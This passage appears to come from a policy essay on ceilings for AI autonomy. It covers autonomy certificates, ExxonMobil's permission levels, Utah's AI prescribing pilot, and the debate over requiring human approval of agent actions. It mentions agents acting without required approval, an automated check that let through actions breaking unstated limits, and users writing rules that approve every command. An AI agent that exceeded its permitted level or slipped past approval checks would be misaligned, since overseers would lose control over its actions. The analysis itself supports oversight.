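Other critics accept the idea of AI prescribing but want a higher standard of proof. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) cites Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks these systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. However, doctors qualify through years of exams and supervised practice across many conditions, so an AI that treats only acne might reasonably face a narrower test, provided it reliably recognises when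 a patient has something else.

### Certificates for AI agents

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an AI agent may operate, on their scale of five user roles from operator to observer. An outside body would issue the certificates, and it could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company.

The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would then run its own private tests. A certificate would cover only a particular set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after, for example, giving the agent access to a database.

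Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at the highest level, with the user as an observer. If it falls short, a person or another AI helps, first by approving or rejecting actions and then by giving more and more guidance. The least help it needs to reach the required rate determines its level.

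This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how independently it acts. Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and an agent completes 60% of tasks alone and 95% when someone approves its actions. The procedure would classify it as an agent that works with an approver, although it completed most of the tasks without one. To enforce a ceiling, the outside body would also have to test whether the agent ever acts without the required approval.

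A certificate also can't ensure that users pay attention. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that can do so alone. An agent with several permission modes would need a certificate for the least restrictive mode its user can reach, even if most people never use that mode.

### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

Under the Allowed Autonomy Level framework, the organisation that uses the agent does the assessment. Zheng, Dong and colleagues developed the framework at the oil company ExxonMobil. Their paper, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval.

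| Allowed level | Description | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out a small task when a person calls on it |
| A2 | Instructions on | Give advice, while people take all the actions |
| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out several steps under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the damage |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
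| A5 | Mind off | Run operations under policies that people set in advance |

Reviewers first rate what the agent can do on a separate scale, C1 to C5. This rating sets the highest level they can consider, so an agent rated C4 can receive A4 at most. They then use the company's risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

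Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company limits to one level below what they can do. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work at A4, but the company allows only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could work at A3, but it may only give advice (A2) because its conclusions are hard to check and installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

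These examples show how the framework works, but not whether the assigned levels are right. Testing that would require comparing errors and costs at different levels. Zheng and colleagues still plan to examine how much the assigned levels vary between applications. If two teams would give the same agent different levels, the ceiling would depend partly on who reviewed it.

Organisations can also limit what an agent can reach. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries for officials. It can work without approval because it can't change any official record. An agent that can submit a legal filing needs much closer supervision, because the filing is hard to reverse even if a person approved it. One solution is to have the agent prepare a draft that an official can correct before submitting it. Such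 limits don't depend on a user staying alert through hundreds of requests, though someone still has to read the draft.

### Who should set the ceiling

Users have good reasons to want to choose the level of assistance themselves. Their needs differ, so a single ceiling will be too low for some of them. The operators of the simulated spacecraft cabin, for example, preferred different levels. Users also know things that a regulator can't, such as which files belong to a colleague.

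People may also work around limits that irritate them. Some Tesla drivers silenced attention reminders by turning a scroll wheel, and some Claude Code users wrote rules that approved every command. A strict limit that people evade can be worse than a looser one they accept, because managers and regulators may believe someone is still checking.

A strict limit on AI assistance has drawbacks even when everyone obeys it. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has too few health workers and long waits for care. If the acne AI is safe, requiring a physician to approve every prescription would keep some patients waiting for no benefit.

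The main argument for limiting assistance is that users don't bear all the risk. A driver who trusts the car too much can kill a pedestrian, and a programmer's mistake can expose customers' data. The pedestrian and the customers had no say in the level of assistance. Users may also supervise poorly, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who missed most of the dangerous commands.

Ceilings can also make it clearer who is accountable. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether Doctronic would be responsible for mistakes as a doctor who signs a prescription is. Nolla's agreement with Utah forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output, which gives it a financial reason not to rush towards lighter review.

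In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued against requiring people to approve every action. It said such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Article 14 mostly takes the same approach, so Anthropic's argument is against rules stricter than the EU's.

One reply is that Anthropic would gain from looser rules. An agent that stops less often is more attractive to customers and can do more paid work. Anthropic also produced much of the evidence that approval works badly, and it sells the automated check that replaces approval.

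This conflict of interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, which only partly supports Anthropic. Surveys by other researchers also found that many developers approve requests without reading them closely. But in Yan's experiment, where people had few requests to answer, reviewing every action worked better than the alternatives. Yang and colleagues also found that Claude Code's automated check often let through actions that broke unstated limits.

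Requiring approval for every action therefore seems unwise for an agent that takes hundreds of them. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo or could harm other people would produce far fewer requests, so users might read them properly. Developers shouldn't decide alone which actions need approval, because they profit when the list is short and other people may be harmed by actions it leaves out.
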